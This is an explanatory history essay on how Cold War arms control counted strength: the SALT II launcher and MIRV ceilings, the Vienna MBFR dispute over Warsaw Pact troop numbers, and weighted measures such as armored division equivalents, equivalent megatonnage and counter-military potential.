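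The Americans wanted equal totals in the second treaty. The Pentagon's history of the talks, *SALT II*, describes the three levels that officials considered in 1972: about 2,200 missile launchers and bombers (the American level), 2,500 (the Soviet level), and 1,500. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought the Soviet level would be the easiest to negotiate but was unsure that Congress would pay to build up to it. In November 1974 President Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, met at Vladivostok and settled on 2,400, of which no more than 1,320 could be MIRVed systems.

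President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (American Presidency Project) sets an aggregate ceiling (a single limit on several kinds of weapon added together) and three nested sublimits within it.

| Ceiling for each side | What counts against it |
|---|---|
| 2,400, falling to 2,250 during 1981 | ICBM launchers, submarine tubes, heavy bombers and ballistic missiles carried by aircraft |
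| 1,320 | Launchers of MIRVed missiles, and bombers with cruise missiles that can fly more than 600 km |
| 1,200 | Launchers of MIRVed missiles only |
| 820 | Launchers of MIRVed land-based missiles only |

(MIRVed ballistic missiles on aircraft would also have counted against the 1,320 and the 1,200, but neither side had any.)

The top ceiling, which included weapons in storage, set the same limit for both sides and required some cuts. In November 1978 the Soviet Union had 2,504 launchers and bombers, so it would have had to remove 104 to meet the initial limit of 2,400 and another 150 to meet the later limit of 2,250. The United States had 2,284 and would have had to remove 34 by the end of 1981.

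The 1,320 ceiling counted MIRVed missiles and cruise-missile bombers together. The Soviet Union had insisted that the treaty cover cruise missiles, in which the United States was ahead. A bomber counted as one unit, like a silo, though the treaty let each bomber of an existing type carry up to twenty long-range cruise missiles. 120 such bombers could therefore carry 2,400 cruise missiles.

The 1,200 ceiling came from a trade that Carter proposed to Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, in September 1977. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Gromyko offered 1,250. Carter held out for 1,200 because it left 120 places that only cruise-missile bombers could fill, which he saw as a balance to the Soviet advantage in very large missiles. He acknowledged that the Soviet Union could use the 120 places too, but the United States was the side that planned to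 fill them.

The 820 ceiling was meant to slow the growth of the threat to American silos. Land-based missiles were more accurate than submarine missiles, so MIRVed land-based missiles were the most useful for destroying silos in a first strike. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told senators in November 1977 that officials had first considered a sublimit on only the largest Soviet missiles, but had come to think a limit on all MIRVed ICBMs was at least as good for the United States (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Briefings on SALT Negotiations*, 1978).

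### Freedom to mix

Within each ceiling, each party had freedom to mix weapons as it chose, subject to the other rules of the treaty. This worked more easily in one direction than in the other, as an invented force shows:

| | First mix | After the shift to silos |
|---|---|---|
| MIRVed missiles in silos | 700 | 820 |
| MIRVed missiles in submarines | 500 | 380 |
| Bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 120 | 120 |
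| Single-warhead missiles and other bombers | 930 | 810 |
| Total | 2,250 | 2,130 |

The first mix is legal. It fills the ceilings of 1,200, 1,320 and 2,250 exactly and leaves 120 places under the 820 ceiling. Suppose the owner wants more MIRVed missiles in silos and fewer at sea. The treaty bans new silos, so the owner has to convert silos that hold single-warhead missiles, and it has to scrap a MIRVed submarine tube for each conversion to stay within 1,200. After 120 conversions it reaches the 820 ceiling and can convert no more, however many submarine tubes it scraps. The shift also frees 120 places under the 2,250 ceiling, which the owner can fill only with single-warhead submarine missiles or with bombers that carry no long-range cruise missiles.

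In the other direction, a side could give up all its silo-based MIRVed missiles and put all 1,200 at sea. It could also scrap 50 MIRVed missiles and have 170 cruise-missile bombers instead of 120. Unused places under an inner ceiling could be used under an outer one, from silos to submarines to bombers, but never the reverse. The treaty let each side design its own force, but the silo-based MIRVed missile was the one weapon whose number a side could not raise past a fixed limit by giving up others.

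### Counting by type

The MIRV limits depended on knowing which launchers held MIRVed missiles, so the negotiators counted by type. Once a party had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, including any that carried a single warhead. Likewise, if one launcher of a type had been developed and tested for MIRVed missiles, every launcher of that type counted as a launcher of MIRVed missiles.

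The hardest case was a group of silos near Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Soviet Ukraine. Carter wanted to count all of them as MIRVed because the Americans could not be certain which ones were. Gromyko called the problem "artificially contrived" and maintained that the Americans could tell the difference by satellite, but he conceded. In return, he relied on Carter's assurance that the Soviet Union could put MIRVs on its largest missiles without a separate limit.

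The type rule determined whether a missile counted as MIRVed but not how many warheads it could carry. At Vance's hearing, Senator John Glenn recalled a 1974 estimate by James Schlesinger, then Secretary of Defense, that the Soviet Union could put as many as 33,000 warheads on its existing missiles if it made them small enough. The treaty addressed this by capping each type of land-based missile at the largest number of warheads in its flight tests up to 1 May 1979.

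| Missile | Most warheads tested |
|---|---|
| Minuteman III (US, land) | 7 |
| Poseidon C-3 (US, submarine) | 14 |
| Trident C-4 (US, submarine) | 7 |
| SS-17 (Soviet, land) | 4 |
| SS-19 (Soviet, land) | 6 |
| SS-18 (Soviet, land) | 10 |
| SS-N-18 (Soviet, submarine) | 7 |

The United States had deployed Minuteman III with three warheads per missile and agreed not to exceed that number. SALT II set a general limit of fourteen warheads on each submarine-launched missile. It also allowed each side to introduce one new type of light ICBM with up to ten warheads.

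Glenn had also warned that a missile might be built to hold 50 warheads but release only four or five in a test, without observers seeing anything wrong. Vance doubted that any government would rely on a system it had never fully tested. The final treaty went further and limited the aiming and release manoeuvres a missile could make in a test, whether or not it released a warhead. It also barred each side from fitting existing MIRVed ICBMs with warheads lighter than the lightest it had already tested on them, which removed much of the reason for making warheads smaller.

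These rules came close to limiting the number of warheads on each missile. But SALT II had no ceiling on total warheads, so a party could replace four-warhead missiles with ten-warhead ones, where the silo rules allowed, without changing its launcher count.

### Light and heavy missiles

The 1972 agreement forbade each side to convert launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation refused to define "heavy". The United States declared unilaterally that it would treat a missile as heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest light missile then in service. The Soviet Union later put the much bigger SS-19 into silos built for a light missile. When a senator suggested in 1975 that Soviet missile changes were a clear violation, Schlesinger replied that one could find a "violation of our interpretation of our unilateral statement" but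 that he was not sure it bound the Soviets. Perry thought the episode showed how literally Moscow read its agreements.

In 1972 the parties had also tried to draw the line by silo size, agreeing not to increase a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 per cent. It was unclear whether this allowed them to increase both width and depth. Widening a silo by 15 per cent increases its volume by about 32 per cent, because volume depends on the square of the width, and deepening it by 15 per cent as well brings the increase to 52 per cent. SALT II limited the increase in volume to 32 per cent, regardless of how a party divided it between width and depth.

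SALT II also defined a heavy missile by weight. An ICBM was heavy if either its launch-weight (its fully loaded weight at launch) or its throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light ICBM in service when the treaty was signed. That missile was the SS-19, the Soviet missile that had caused the dispute. The treaty also banned any ICBM heavier than the SS-18, the largest heavy missile, and any submarine missile heavier than the SS-19.

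The treaty gives none of these weights in tonnes. It uses weight to classify missiles but sets no ceiling on total launch-weight or throw-weight. Within the heavy class, the parties went back to counting launchers. The bans on new silos and on conversion kept the Soviet Union at its existing 308 launchers for heavy missiles and the United States at zero modern heavy missiles.

### The objection to equal launchers

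American critics argued that equal numbers of launchers concealed unequal forces. *Brown's Deceit on Warhead Limits*, an article in the archive of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, compares the number of warheads on each side's MIRVed ICBMs. The Soviet Union could have 308 SS-18s with ten warheads each and 512 SS-19s with six each, a total of 6,152 warheads on its 820 launchers. The United States had 550 Minuteman IIIs with three each, a total of 1,650.

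That comparison sets the most the Soviet Union could build against what the United States already had. If the United States also went to 820, by putting the one new type of missile it was allowed, with ten warheads, into 270 more of its existing silos, it would have 4,350 warheads on MIRVed ICBMs. The Soviet maximum was still more than 40 per cent higher, partly because of the heavy missiles. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks and came to oppose the treaty, listed the one-sided right to heavy missiles first among the American concessions. In another part of his recollections, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny*, he said the Americans had thought they could tolerate a Soviet lead in warheads while their own missiles were more accurate, but warhead numbers came to matter more once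 the Soviet Union caught up in accuracy.

Vance had answered an earlier version of this criticism by saying that it compared ICBMs only with ICBMs, when deterrence depended on the whole force. The American strength was at sea and in bombers. Schlesinger had rejected that reasoning in August 1974, when Kissinger suggested letting the Soviet Union have more launchers in exchange for an American lead in MIRVed ones. Schlesinger argued that Poseidon's many warheads were too weak and inaccurate to destroy silos, and he wanted the two sides to have roughly equal throw-weight. Vance was asking whether the United States could still retaliate after an attack, while Schlesinger was asking whether it could still destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. Submarine warheads were very useful for retaliation but much less useful against silos, so no count of launchers or warheads could have satisfied both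 men.

The negotiators also argued that the treaty was better than no treaty. Vance admitted that the Soviet Union would probably still become able to damage the Minuteman force very heavily eventually, but he expected the threat to be worse without limits. Supporters of the 1972 agreement had argued similarly, according to testimony by one of its critics, reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022). Papers Past's *Soviets rejected bigger cuts, say treaty advocates* reported that by July 1979 officials were telling the Senate that Moscow had refused deeper cuts and that they hoped to get them in the next round.

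Some supporters of arms control criticized SALT II for a different reason. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Foreign Relations Committee Urged to Shrink SALT II* (1979), the federation's director backed the treaty but complained that it restricted features of the arsenals that had already stopped growing, and he wanted percentage cuts every year. The Senate never voted on the treaty and neither country ratified it, but according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, both kept to its terms until 1986.

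## Soldiers in the Vienna force reduction talks, 1973–1989

On 30 October 1973, twelve members of NATO and seven of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact opened talks in Vienna on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR). The talks covered troops in West Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms*, the Soviet Union insisted on leaving out Hungary, and France refused to take part, though NATO tacitly agreed to count the three French divisions in West Germany in its own total.

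Both alliances entered the Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) talks mainly for reasons other than cutting forces. Brady (1981) explains in *Negotiating European Security* that the Soviet Union agreed to the talks to get a conference on European security. In Washington, Senator Mike Mansfield was leading a campaign to bring American troops home from Europe. The Nixon administration could answer that it would be foolish to withdraw them unilaterally when it might get Soviet withdrawals in return.

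### Why the negotiators counted men

Because every army has soldiers, negotiators can limit them without deciding how many anti-tank missiles equal a tank. A limit on soldiers also matched the debate in Congress over how many Americans should serve in Europe. But a headcount is a crude measure of military worth, since a musician counts as much as a tank gunner. It also doesn't account for geography, since a Soviet soldier withdrawn from East Germany could return overland, while an American had to cross the Atlantic.

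NATO's agreed position was to seek approximate parity through a common manpower ceiling (NATO, 1973). Each alliance would come down to about 700,000 ground troops, or 900,000 with air forces included. In a first phase, the United States would withdraw 29,000 men and leave their equipment behind, while the Soviet Union would withdraw a tank army of 68,000 men with its 1,700 tanks. The West was therefore proposing a ceiling counted in men while also seeking the withdrawal of Soviet tanks.

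The East first proposed that both sides cut their forces by the same percentage, about 17 per cent over three years, and that the cuts include aircraft, nuclear weapons and other arms. Its delegates said the two alliances were already equal, so equal cuts would keep them equal. The West believed the Pact had more men, in which case equal percentage cuts would have preserved the Pact's lead.

The two sides also disagreed about whether ceilings should apply to alliances or to individual countries. The West wanted one ceiling for each alliance, so that if Belgium cut its army, another ally could make up the difference. This was a kind of freedom to mix, applied to nationalities instead of weapons. The East wanted a ceiling for each country because it feared that the ally filling the gaps would be West Germany, which already supplied nearly half of NATO's troops in the area. In 1980 the East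 moved to a compromise under which no country could supply more than half of its alliance's 900,000 men. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had floated a similar compromise the year before.

### Two figures for the same troops

The West presented its first estimates in November 1973. It put Warsaw Pact ground forces in the area at 925,000, of whom 460,000 were Soviet, and NATO's at 777,000, of whom 193,000 were American. American officials had based their plans on a figure of 390,000 Soviet troops until that July, when the CIA reported at least 70,000 more.

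The East first gave its own figures in June 1976. The table compares them with the Western estimates for the same date, 1 January 1976. Both sets of figures come from Brady's account, either directly or by calculation.

| Warsaw Pact forces in the area | Eastern figure | Western estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | 805,000 | more than 960,000 | more than 155,000 |
| Air | 182,300 | 200,000 | 17,700 |
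| Total | 987,300 | more than 1,160,000 | more than 172,000 |

A briefing by the CIA (1976) that August used rounder numbers, 950,000 ground troops for the Pact and 790,000 for NATO. The Pact had about a fifth more men than NATO by the Western figure, but the two alliances were within about 2 per cent of each other by the Eastern figure, as the East had always maintained.

In March 1978 both sides broke their totals down further, and the gap was largest for Soviet and Polish troops. That June the East accepted the Western goal of a common ceiling at 700,000, on condition that the West accept Eastern figures for Eastern forces. The West refused. Both sides produced new data for 1 January 1980, and the gap was again about 150,000. Random mistakes would probably have shifted over four years, so the steady gap suggests that one side consistently left people out or the other consistently included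 them.

### Who counts as a soldier

Brady thought the explanation might lie in definitions. NATO counted everyone who wore an army uniform, while the East counted everyone who did a job normally assigned to ground forces. NATO would count a uniformed conscript who spent his service building roads, but the East could leave him out as a construction worker. If a Western army hired a civilian firm to build the same road, neither rule would count the workers. Uniformed border guards and security policemen raise the same difficulty as the conscript. The rules can also differ in the opposite direction, because a civilian mechanic who repairs tanks does a soldier's job without the uniform.

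The American count depended heavily on soldiers outside the combat divisions. The CIA's *Assessed Manpower of Warsaw Pact Forces in the NATO Guidelines Area, 1983* (1984) covered "all active-duty uniformed military servicemen, except naval personnel" and arrived at 992,000 ground troops. Only 506,500 of them served in divisions, the large combat formations that intelligence agencies knew best. That year the analysts added Soviet troops who worked in shops, officers' clubs, garrison services, sports organisations and bands. These additions and a reassessment of local commandants' offices raised the total by about 9,100. The analysts also added 1,650 men for two newly identified East German construction units.

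The Western estimate could also have been wrong. Analysts could not count men directly, so they identified units and estimated the number of men in each. For several years they assumed that Soviet divisions were gaining men as they gained new sub-units. New evidence showed that some of this expansion had added no men, and the 1983 estimate for Soviet divisions fell by 11,800. The analysts warned that they might also be including civilians or counting some men in training and supply units twice. *MBFR Options* (1983), by the American Interagency Group on NATO Conventional Forces and Arms Control, reports low confidence in any estimate for non-combat units, which made up about a quarter of Pact ground forces. A quarter of 992,000 is 248,000, well above the disputed gap.

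The East may have deliberately understated its numbers. It had an obvious motive, since a lower starting figure meant fewer men to withdraw. Minutes of a July 1988 meeting of Warsaw Pact defence ministers, published by the history centre RRCHNM, record the Soviet minister, Dmitry Yazov, urging his colleagues to report truthfully because the enemy knew the real figures. This suggests that his colleagues needed some persuading to be honest, but it does not establish that the 1976 data were false. Differing definitions, Western error and Eastern understatement could each account for part of the gap.

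### Why agreed cuts could not close the gap

Both sides had accepted 700,000 as the destination by 1978, but they still disagreed about how many men had to leave. Taking the Western estimate as 960,000:

| Warsaw Pact ground troops | On Eastern figures | On Western figures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting strength | 805,000 | 960,000 |
| Cut needed to reach 700,000 | 105,000 | 260,000 |
| Left if 105,000 go | 700,000 | 855,000 |
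| Left if 260,000 go | 545,000 | 700,000 |

NATO needed to cut about 91,000 men to reach 700,000. If the Pact withdrew 105,000, the West would believe that the Pact still had 155,000 too many. If the Pact withdrew 260,000, the East would believe that it had been persuaded to keep only 545,000 men against NATO's 700,000, so each side could sincerely regard the other's proposal as a demand for superiority.

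Equal percentage cuts would not have helped. On the 1976 figures, a 17 per cent cut would have removed about 137,000 Pact men by the Eastern count and 163,000 by the Western one. NATO would have come down to about 657,000. The Pact would have come down to 668,000 by the Eastern count, which is close to parity, or to 797,000 by the Western count, about 140,000 more than NATO.

SALT had avoided this kind of quarrel because satellites could count the silos left after a reduction, regardless of the figures given at the start. For the Vienna talks, the interagency group had high confidence that, with agreed verification measures, American intelligence could judge the size of a Soviet withdrawal. It thought the same measures would only modestly improve the monitoring of a ceiling afterwards, and it had low confidence in promptly detecting violations of up to several tens of thousands of men. Because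 the West did not expect to be able to count the troops who stayed, it would have had to subtract the withdrawal from the starting figure, and any error in that figure would have carried over in full.

Even the ceiling was provisional, so the West's 1982 draft treaty put the figures 700,000 and 900,000 in brackets. In its guidance to the negotiators, NATO (1982) explained that the aim had not changed, but that the sides would have to resolve the data question before setting precise figures.

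### The offer of December 1985

By 1983 West Germany and Britain wanted to postpone agreement on the data. The American interagency group considered two ways to do so. The parties could sign a treaty first and agree on the data before any troops left, or the first American and Soviet troops could leave before the parties agreed on the data. If the data talks failed under the second option, the United States would already have withdrawn 13,000 men and might find it politically impossible to send them back.

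On 5 December 1985, NATO proposed smaller reductions and dropped its demand that the two sides agree on Eastern troop levels before signing, according to President Reagan's statement, published by the Reagan Library (1985). The United States would withdraw 5,000 men and the Soviet Union 11,500, roughly in proportion to their forces in the area. Both alliances would then promise not to increase their forces there for three years. The British foreign secretary, Sir Geoffrey Howe, told Parliament that prior agreement on data had been "the principal stumbling block" for many years, as Hansard (1985) records.

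In return, the West wanted inspections to check how many soldiers remained as well as how many left. After the first withdrawals, the parties would exchange figures for their forces, and inspectors would check those figures. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets and US -- edging closer to an agreement at Vienna*, they would inspect a sample of arbitrarily chosen units, and the East would have an equal right to inspect NATO.

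Suppose the East lists 1,000 units averaging 800 men, for a total of 800,000. If inspectors choose 50 units at random and find an average of 950 men, the true total for the listed units is probably nearer 950,000. But because inspectors can draw only from the list, they would miss any unit left off it, such as a construction battalion. The two sides would also have to agree on whether to count support troops such as cooks. The interagency group had warned that inspections would provide useful evidence but not replace estimates, and that neither side would accept a full headcount because it would be too intrusive. The group also saw a possible benefit in inspections, because the East might quietly reduce its forces to the declared size before they began.

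The 11,500 Soviet soldiers who would have left in the first withdrawals amounted to less than a tenth of the disputed gap. Between 1982 and 1983, the American estimate of Pact forces had risen by more than that, 14,500 men, largely because analysts had revised their assumptions and identified more units.

The East did not accept the inspections. In March 1986 the White House complained that the Soviet Union and its allies had not responded constructively (The American Presidency Project, 1986). In May it accused them of rejecting the proposals and returning to verification ideas two or three years old (Reagan Library, 1986). These are one party's accounts, but the talks were in fact deadlocked. A year later the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Force Reduction Talks Resume in Vienna* reported that the sides were still far apart on verification and that only a first agreement on fewer than 20,000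 American and Soviet troops seemed possible. The talks closed in 1989 without a treaty, and a new negotiation limited equipment instead of soldiers.

### The unit or the politics

The argument against using soldiers as the unit is that they were too hard to define and observe. Greater openness did not solve this problem. In January 1989 the Warsaw Pact published its most detailed account yet of its forces, this time covering all of Europe. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* set the Pact's figures beside NATO's. An earlier report in the same newspaper, *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*, had given a third set from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research body.

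| Source of the count | Warsaw Pact | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw Pact | 3.6 million | 3.7 million |
| NATO | 3.1 million | 2.2 million |
| International Institute for Strategic Studies | 2.14 million | 2.34 million |

Even after secrecy eased, the alliances could not agree on who had more men. Much of the difference between their counts came from whom each included. An American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data* objected that the Pact had included naval forces and American troops assigned to missions outside Europe.

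The argument for blaming politics rather than the unit of account starts from what each side wanted. Christoph Bluth, drawing on East German military archives, finds that the Pact sought to preserve its advantages while constraining West Germany's forces, which would have given its governments little reason to help clear up the data. Western governments were not in a hurry either. The American paper of 1983 warned that even a partial agreement would increase pressure to cut defence budgets, and it described the talks as a useful way of holding off Congress. Brady reports that some Western critics opposed the common ceiling because Soviet reinforcements could arrive much faster. On this view, the data dispute suited both sides, and they would still have had a dispute if the talks had used a different unit.

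The West's 1985 offer does not settle which of these views is right. The West dropped its requirement to agree on the data beforehand and still got no treaty, but the inspections would have reopened the same dispute. Politics probably explains why the talks failed, since governments that badly wanted a treaty could have negotiated a common definition and accepted intrusive inspection. They needed so much of both because the treaty would have limited soldiers. Such a ceiling required each alliance to show the other its supply depots, construction crews and barracks rolls, and in the 1970s and early 1980s the Soviet Union was not going to do that for a cut of a few tens of thousands.

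## Simple counts and weighted indices of military strength, 1971–1990

Weapons vary much more than soldiers do, but a simple count gives a new tank the same score as one built thirty years earlier. Counting divisions is little better. Lussier (1988), in *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance in Europe*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, noted that American heavy divisions averaged more than 16,000 soldiers and Soviet tank divisions about 10,500, while some airborne divisions had no tanks. Nuclear counts also ignored such differences. According to Santa Fe Corporation's *Measures and Trends U.S. and U.S.S.R. Strategic Force Effectiveness* (1978), a count of submarine tubes gave a tube for an old Soviet missile with a range of about 310 nautical miles the same score as a tube for a missile with a range of 4,200.

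Analysts tried to correct for this with weighted indices, which give each weapon a judged value and add up the values. Major General Paul Gorman, writing in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (1979), traced the American versions to "firepower scores" that the US Army had used since at least its Louisiana manoeuvres of 1941.

### Scoring a division

In the early 1970s a U.S. Army agency developed a fuller method, WEI/WUV, which combined weapon effectiveness indices with weighted unit values. The Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017) describes it as one of several attempts to solve the problem.

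The effectiveness index compares a weapon with a standard weapon of the same type. For tanks, Gorman gives this version:

E = 0.60F + 0.15M + 0.25S

F is firepower, M is mobility and S is survivability. The standard tank, the American M60A1, scores 1.00. Firepower is a weighted sum of seven features, in which the chance of destroying a target counts for 59 per cent and the ability to fight at night for 3 per cent. The weights in the main formula came from a Delphi poll, in which experts answer questions in repeated rounds and can revise their answers. Gorman remarked that American soldiers tended to favour firepower.

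The Army then gave each category of weapon a weight for its contribution to a unit's mission, again by pooling the opinions of military experts. For defensive operations in Europe, a tank had a weight of 94 and a rifle 3.7. A division's score is

score = Σ (n × E × W)

where n is the number of weapons of one type, E is their effectiveness index and W is the weight of their category. Dividing the result by the score of a standard US armoured division, 130,458 points, gives the division's value in armored division equivalents (ADEs). Lussier's sample American division scored 122,305 points, or 0.94 ADEs.

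This example applies the Army's category weights to two small divisions with invented numbers and ratings. An infantry fighting vehicle has guns or missiles to attack other vehicles, while an armoured personnel carrier mainly transports soldiers.

| | Division A | Division B |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks (weight 94) | 200 rated 1.30: 24,440 points | 300 rated 0.80: 22,560 points |
| Artillery (weight 99) | 100 rated 1.00: 9,900 points | 120 rated 0.90: 10,692 points |
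| Fighting vehicles (weight 71) | 150 rated 1.00: 10,650 points | none |
| Personnel carriers (weight 30) | none | 150 rated 1.00: 4,500 points |
| Total | 44,990 points | 37,752 points |

Division B has 50 per cent more tanks than Division A, more guns and the same number of other vehicles, but its score is only 84 per cent of Division A's.

### NATO and the Warsaw Pact

Gorman recalled that more than one Director of Central Intelligence had asked about estimates of Warsaw Pact forces, "What does it all add up to?" The answer depended on whether analysts weighted the forces. The table compares ratios for central Europe, with the Pact's figure first.

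| Forces compared | Simple count | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions, CIA paper of 1977 | 2.3 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Divisions, Lussier, 1988 | 1.7 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Aircraft ten days after mobilisation, Lussier, 1988 | 1 to 1.1 | 1 to 1.5 |

In Lussier's comparison, the Pact's 121 divisions came to 75 ADEs and NATO's 72 came to 49. NATO gained from the weighting because its divisions were larger and its weapons generally better. (The aircraft scores come from a similar index devised by a private company.)

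Tanks probably followed the same pattern. One analyst cited by Gorman counted 22,000 Pact medium tanks against 7,400 for NATO in 1977, or 3.0 to 1. Another, Phillip Karber, put the weighted ratio that year at 2.5 to 1, though the two studies may not have covered exactly the same units.

Karber's figures also show changes that a simple count would have missed. Between 1965 and 1977 the Pact's stock of light antitank weapons grew by 28 per cent in number and 131 per cent in weighted value. Its tank force grew by 30 per cent in number and 45 per cent in weighted value, while NATO's grew by 12 and 26 per cent. Weighting made NATO's position look better in any one year, but it also made the Pact's modernisation more visible.

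The scores were less reliable than their decimals suggest. Gorman's list rates the Soviet T-80 tank at 1.46 and the British Chieftain at 1.28, while Lussier treats the two as about equally capable. Weighting also cannot correct an inaccurate count. The CIA paper gave American mechanised divisions 270 tanks each, but Gorman, who had taken command of one of the two such divisions in Germany the month before the paper appeared, reported that his had 392.

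Assumptions about timing affected the ratio more than the weights did. In Lussier's most favourable case for NATO, in which France fought, Poland and Czechoslovakia stayed out and NATO mobilised at once, the Pact's advantage in ADEs never exceeded 1.3 to 1 in the first 90 days. In her least favourable case, it reached 3.7 to 1 within a few days and never fell below 1.7. Switching from divisions to ADEs had lowered the ratio only from 1.7 to 1.5.

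Analysts in the 1980s used ADEs as a common unit but still disagreed about the balance. According to Lussier, *Measuring the European Conventional Balance* (Posen, 1984) estimated that in five weeks of war NATO aircraft could destroy nine Pact ADEs, while Pact aircraft destroyed four of NATO's. William Kaufmann valued NATO's air support at two and two-thirds ADEs. A 1979 Pentagon study estimated that NATO's aircraft might destroy vehicles worth 17 ADEs in 30 days. These estimates measure slightly different things, but they still differ greatly.

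Analysts also disagreed about what ratio would be dangerous. Lussier cites John Mearsheimer's work and two earlier budget office studies for the view that NATO could stop an invasion if it held the Pact's overall advantage to somewhere between 1.2 and 2.0 to 1. Her middle case, at 1.5 to 1.7, fell inside that range. In *Is NATO Decisively Outnumbered?* (1988), Posen judged the two sides' ground forces roughly equal once NATO got credit for its spending on command and logistics. Thomson was more pessimistic in *An Unfavorable Situation* (1988), a paper for the research institute RAND.

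### Equivalent megatons and counter-military potential

For nuclear weapons, the obvious alternative to counting warheads is to add up their explosive yield. But a 20-megaton bomb does not do twenty times the damage of a 1-megaton bomb. The volume that a blast subjects to a given pressure grows in proportion to the yield, so the radius grows with the cube root of the yield. The area on the ground grows with the square of the radius. Analysts therefore defined equivalent megatonnage (EMT) as

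EMT = N × Y^(2/3)

where N is the number of warheads and Y is the yield of each in megatons. By this formula the 20-megaton bomb scores about 7.4. A 100-kiloton warhead scores 0.1^(2/3), or 0.215, so ten of them score 2.15, against 1 for a single 1-megaton warhead with the same total yield. Santa Fe Corporation used the square root of the yield for warheads above a megaton, since the blast from a very large bomb spreads beyond the edge of most cities. On that rule a 10-megaton warhead scores 3.2 instead of 4.6.

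EMT suits cities, which are large and easily damaged. Against a missile silo, a near miss with a large warhead may achieve nothing, so analysts added accuracy. Their measure of miss distance was the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aiming point within which half the warheads should land. Counter-military potential (CMP) divides EMT by the square of this distance:

CMP = N × Y^(2/3) / CEP²

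| Invented missile load | Total yield | EMT | CMP (CEP in nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1-megaton warhead, CEP 0.5 | 1 megaton | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Ten 100-kiloton warheads, CEP 0.5 | 1 megaton | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Ten 100-kiloton warheads, CEP 0.25 | 1 megaton | 2.15 | 34.5 |

All three loads have the same yield, but the last scores more than eight times as high as the first against hard targets. Halving the miss distance has the same effect on CMP as multiplying the yield by eight. Greater accuracy had allowed both superpowers to fit smaller warheads, and MIRVs then required them, because several warheads had to share one missile. A force measured by total yield could therefore appear to shrink while its threat to silos grew.

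The choice of measure could also reverse the ranking of the two countries. Santa Fe Corporation projected that in 1986 the United States would lead in the number of separately aimed warheads, while the Soviet Union would lead by 2.1 to 1 in equivalent megatonnage (EMT).

EMT includes blast that falls on empty fields outside a city, and CMP leaves out how strong a silo is and the fact that it can be destroyed only once. If a warhead already has a 99 per cent chance of destroying its target, halving its miss distance quadruples its CMP but adds at most one percentage point to that chance. Researchers still use both measures. The dataset that Our World in Data (2025) presents gives EMT and CMP for the strategic forces of every nuclear-armed state from 1945 to 2010.

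### The case against weighting

A weapon's worth depends on where and how an army uses it. The weight of 94 for a tank applied to defence in Europe, and the Army used different weights for attack. A tank is worth less in a forest or a city, and an antitank missile is worth little against an enemy without tanks.

The WEI/WUV formula also assumes that the thousandth weapon of a kind adds as much as the first. As a result, the 2,295 rifles and machine guns in Lussier's sample division scored 10,088 points, more than the 9,504 for all its howitzers and rocket launchers. She warned against using the scores to design a division, since the designer would buy only the weapons that gave the most points for the money.

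The method also left out supply, training, leadership and morale. Lussier asked whether an American reservist, who trained every year, was worth 2.0 Soviet reservists or 1.5, and thought any answer would be subjective. Leaving out supply probably understated NATO's relative strength, because NATO devoted more of its resources to logistics than the Pact did.

A theatre-wide total also does not show where the forces are. Lussier found that in single sectors of the front, the Pact's advantage stayed below 1.5 to 1 on almost every day against an American corps but could exceed 3 to 1 against a corps in the north. She then ran a model by Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution that simulates combat losses and retreats. In the simulation, the American corps lost no ground, while the northern corps fell back a long way.

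Defenders of weighting can reply that a simple count has weights too. A count of tanks gives every tank a weight of one and every other weapon a weight of zero. In the invented example, counting every weapon as one gives Division A 450 and Division B 570, or 27 per cent more. An unweighted count of vehicles gives a personnel carrier the same weight as a tank, though few officers would say the two are worth the same.

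This is a good argument for analysts to show their weights, but it does not make any particular set of weights right. Suppose a second panel of experts rates Division A's tanks at 1.15 instead of 1.30 and gives its fighting vehicles the same weight as personnel carriers. A's score falls to 36,020, below B's unchanged 37,752, so B now ranks as the stronger division, although neither panel has made an arithmetical mistake.

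### Scores and the results of battles

Analysts have rarely tested whether such scores predict who wins. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, complains that modellers fill gaps in the evidence with expert judgement and have been reluctant to check the results against real battles. Most available tests concern cruder measures, such as troop numbers and military budgets.

Numbers matter when armies are otherwise alike. In 49 battles of the American Civil War for which the Dupuy Institute gives force ratios, attackers won about 14 per cent of the time when outnumbered, 31 per cent when they had one to two times as many men as the defenders, and 67 per cent when they had more than twice as many. The last group contains only nine battles. Both armies had officers trained at the same academy, used similar weapons and fought in the same style, so this war is about the best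 case for a simple headcount.

Comparisons across unlike countries give weaker results. In *The Poverty of Statistics*, Ludvík examined nine great-power conflicts over 160 years and found that the side with higher military spending won six, while the side with the larger peacetime army won four. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports that the political scientist Michael Beckley studied 381 battles fought since 1900 and found that a country's income per head was the best single predictor of victory. It adds that in earlier studies, material resources had predicted victory no better than chance.

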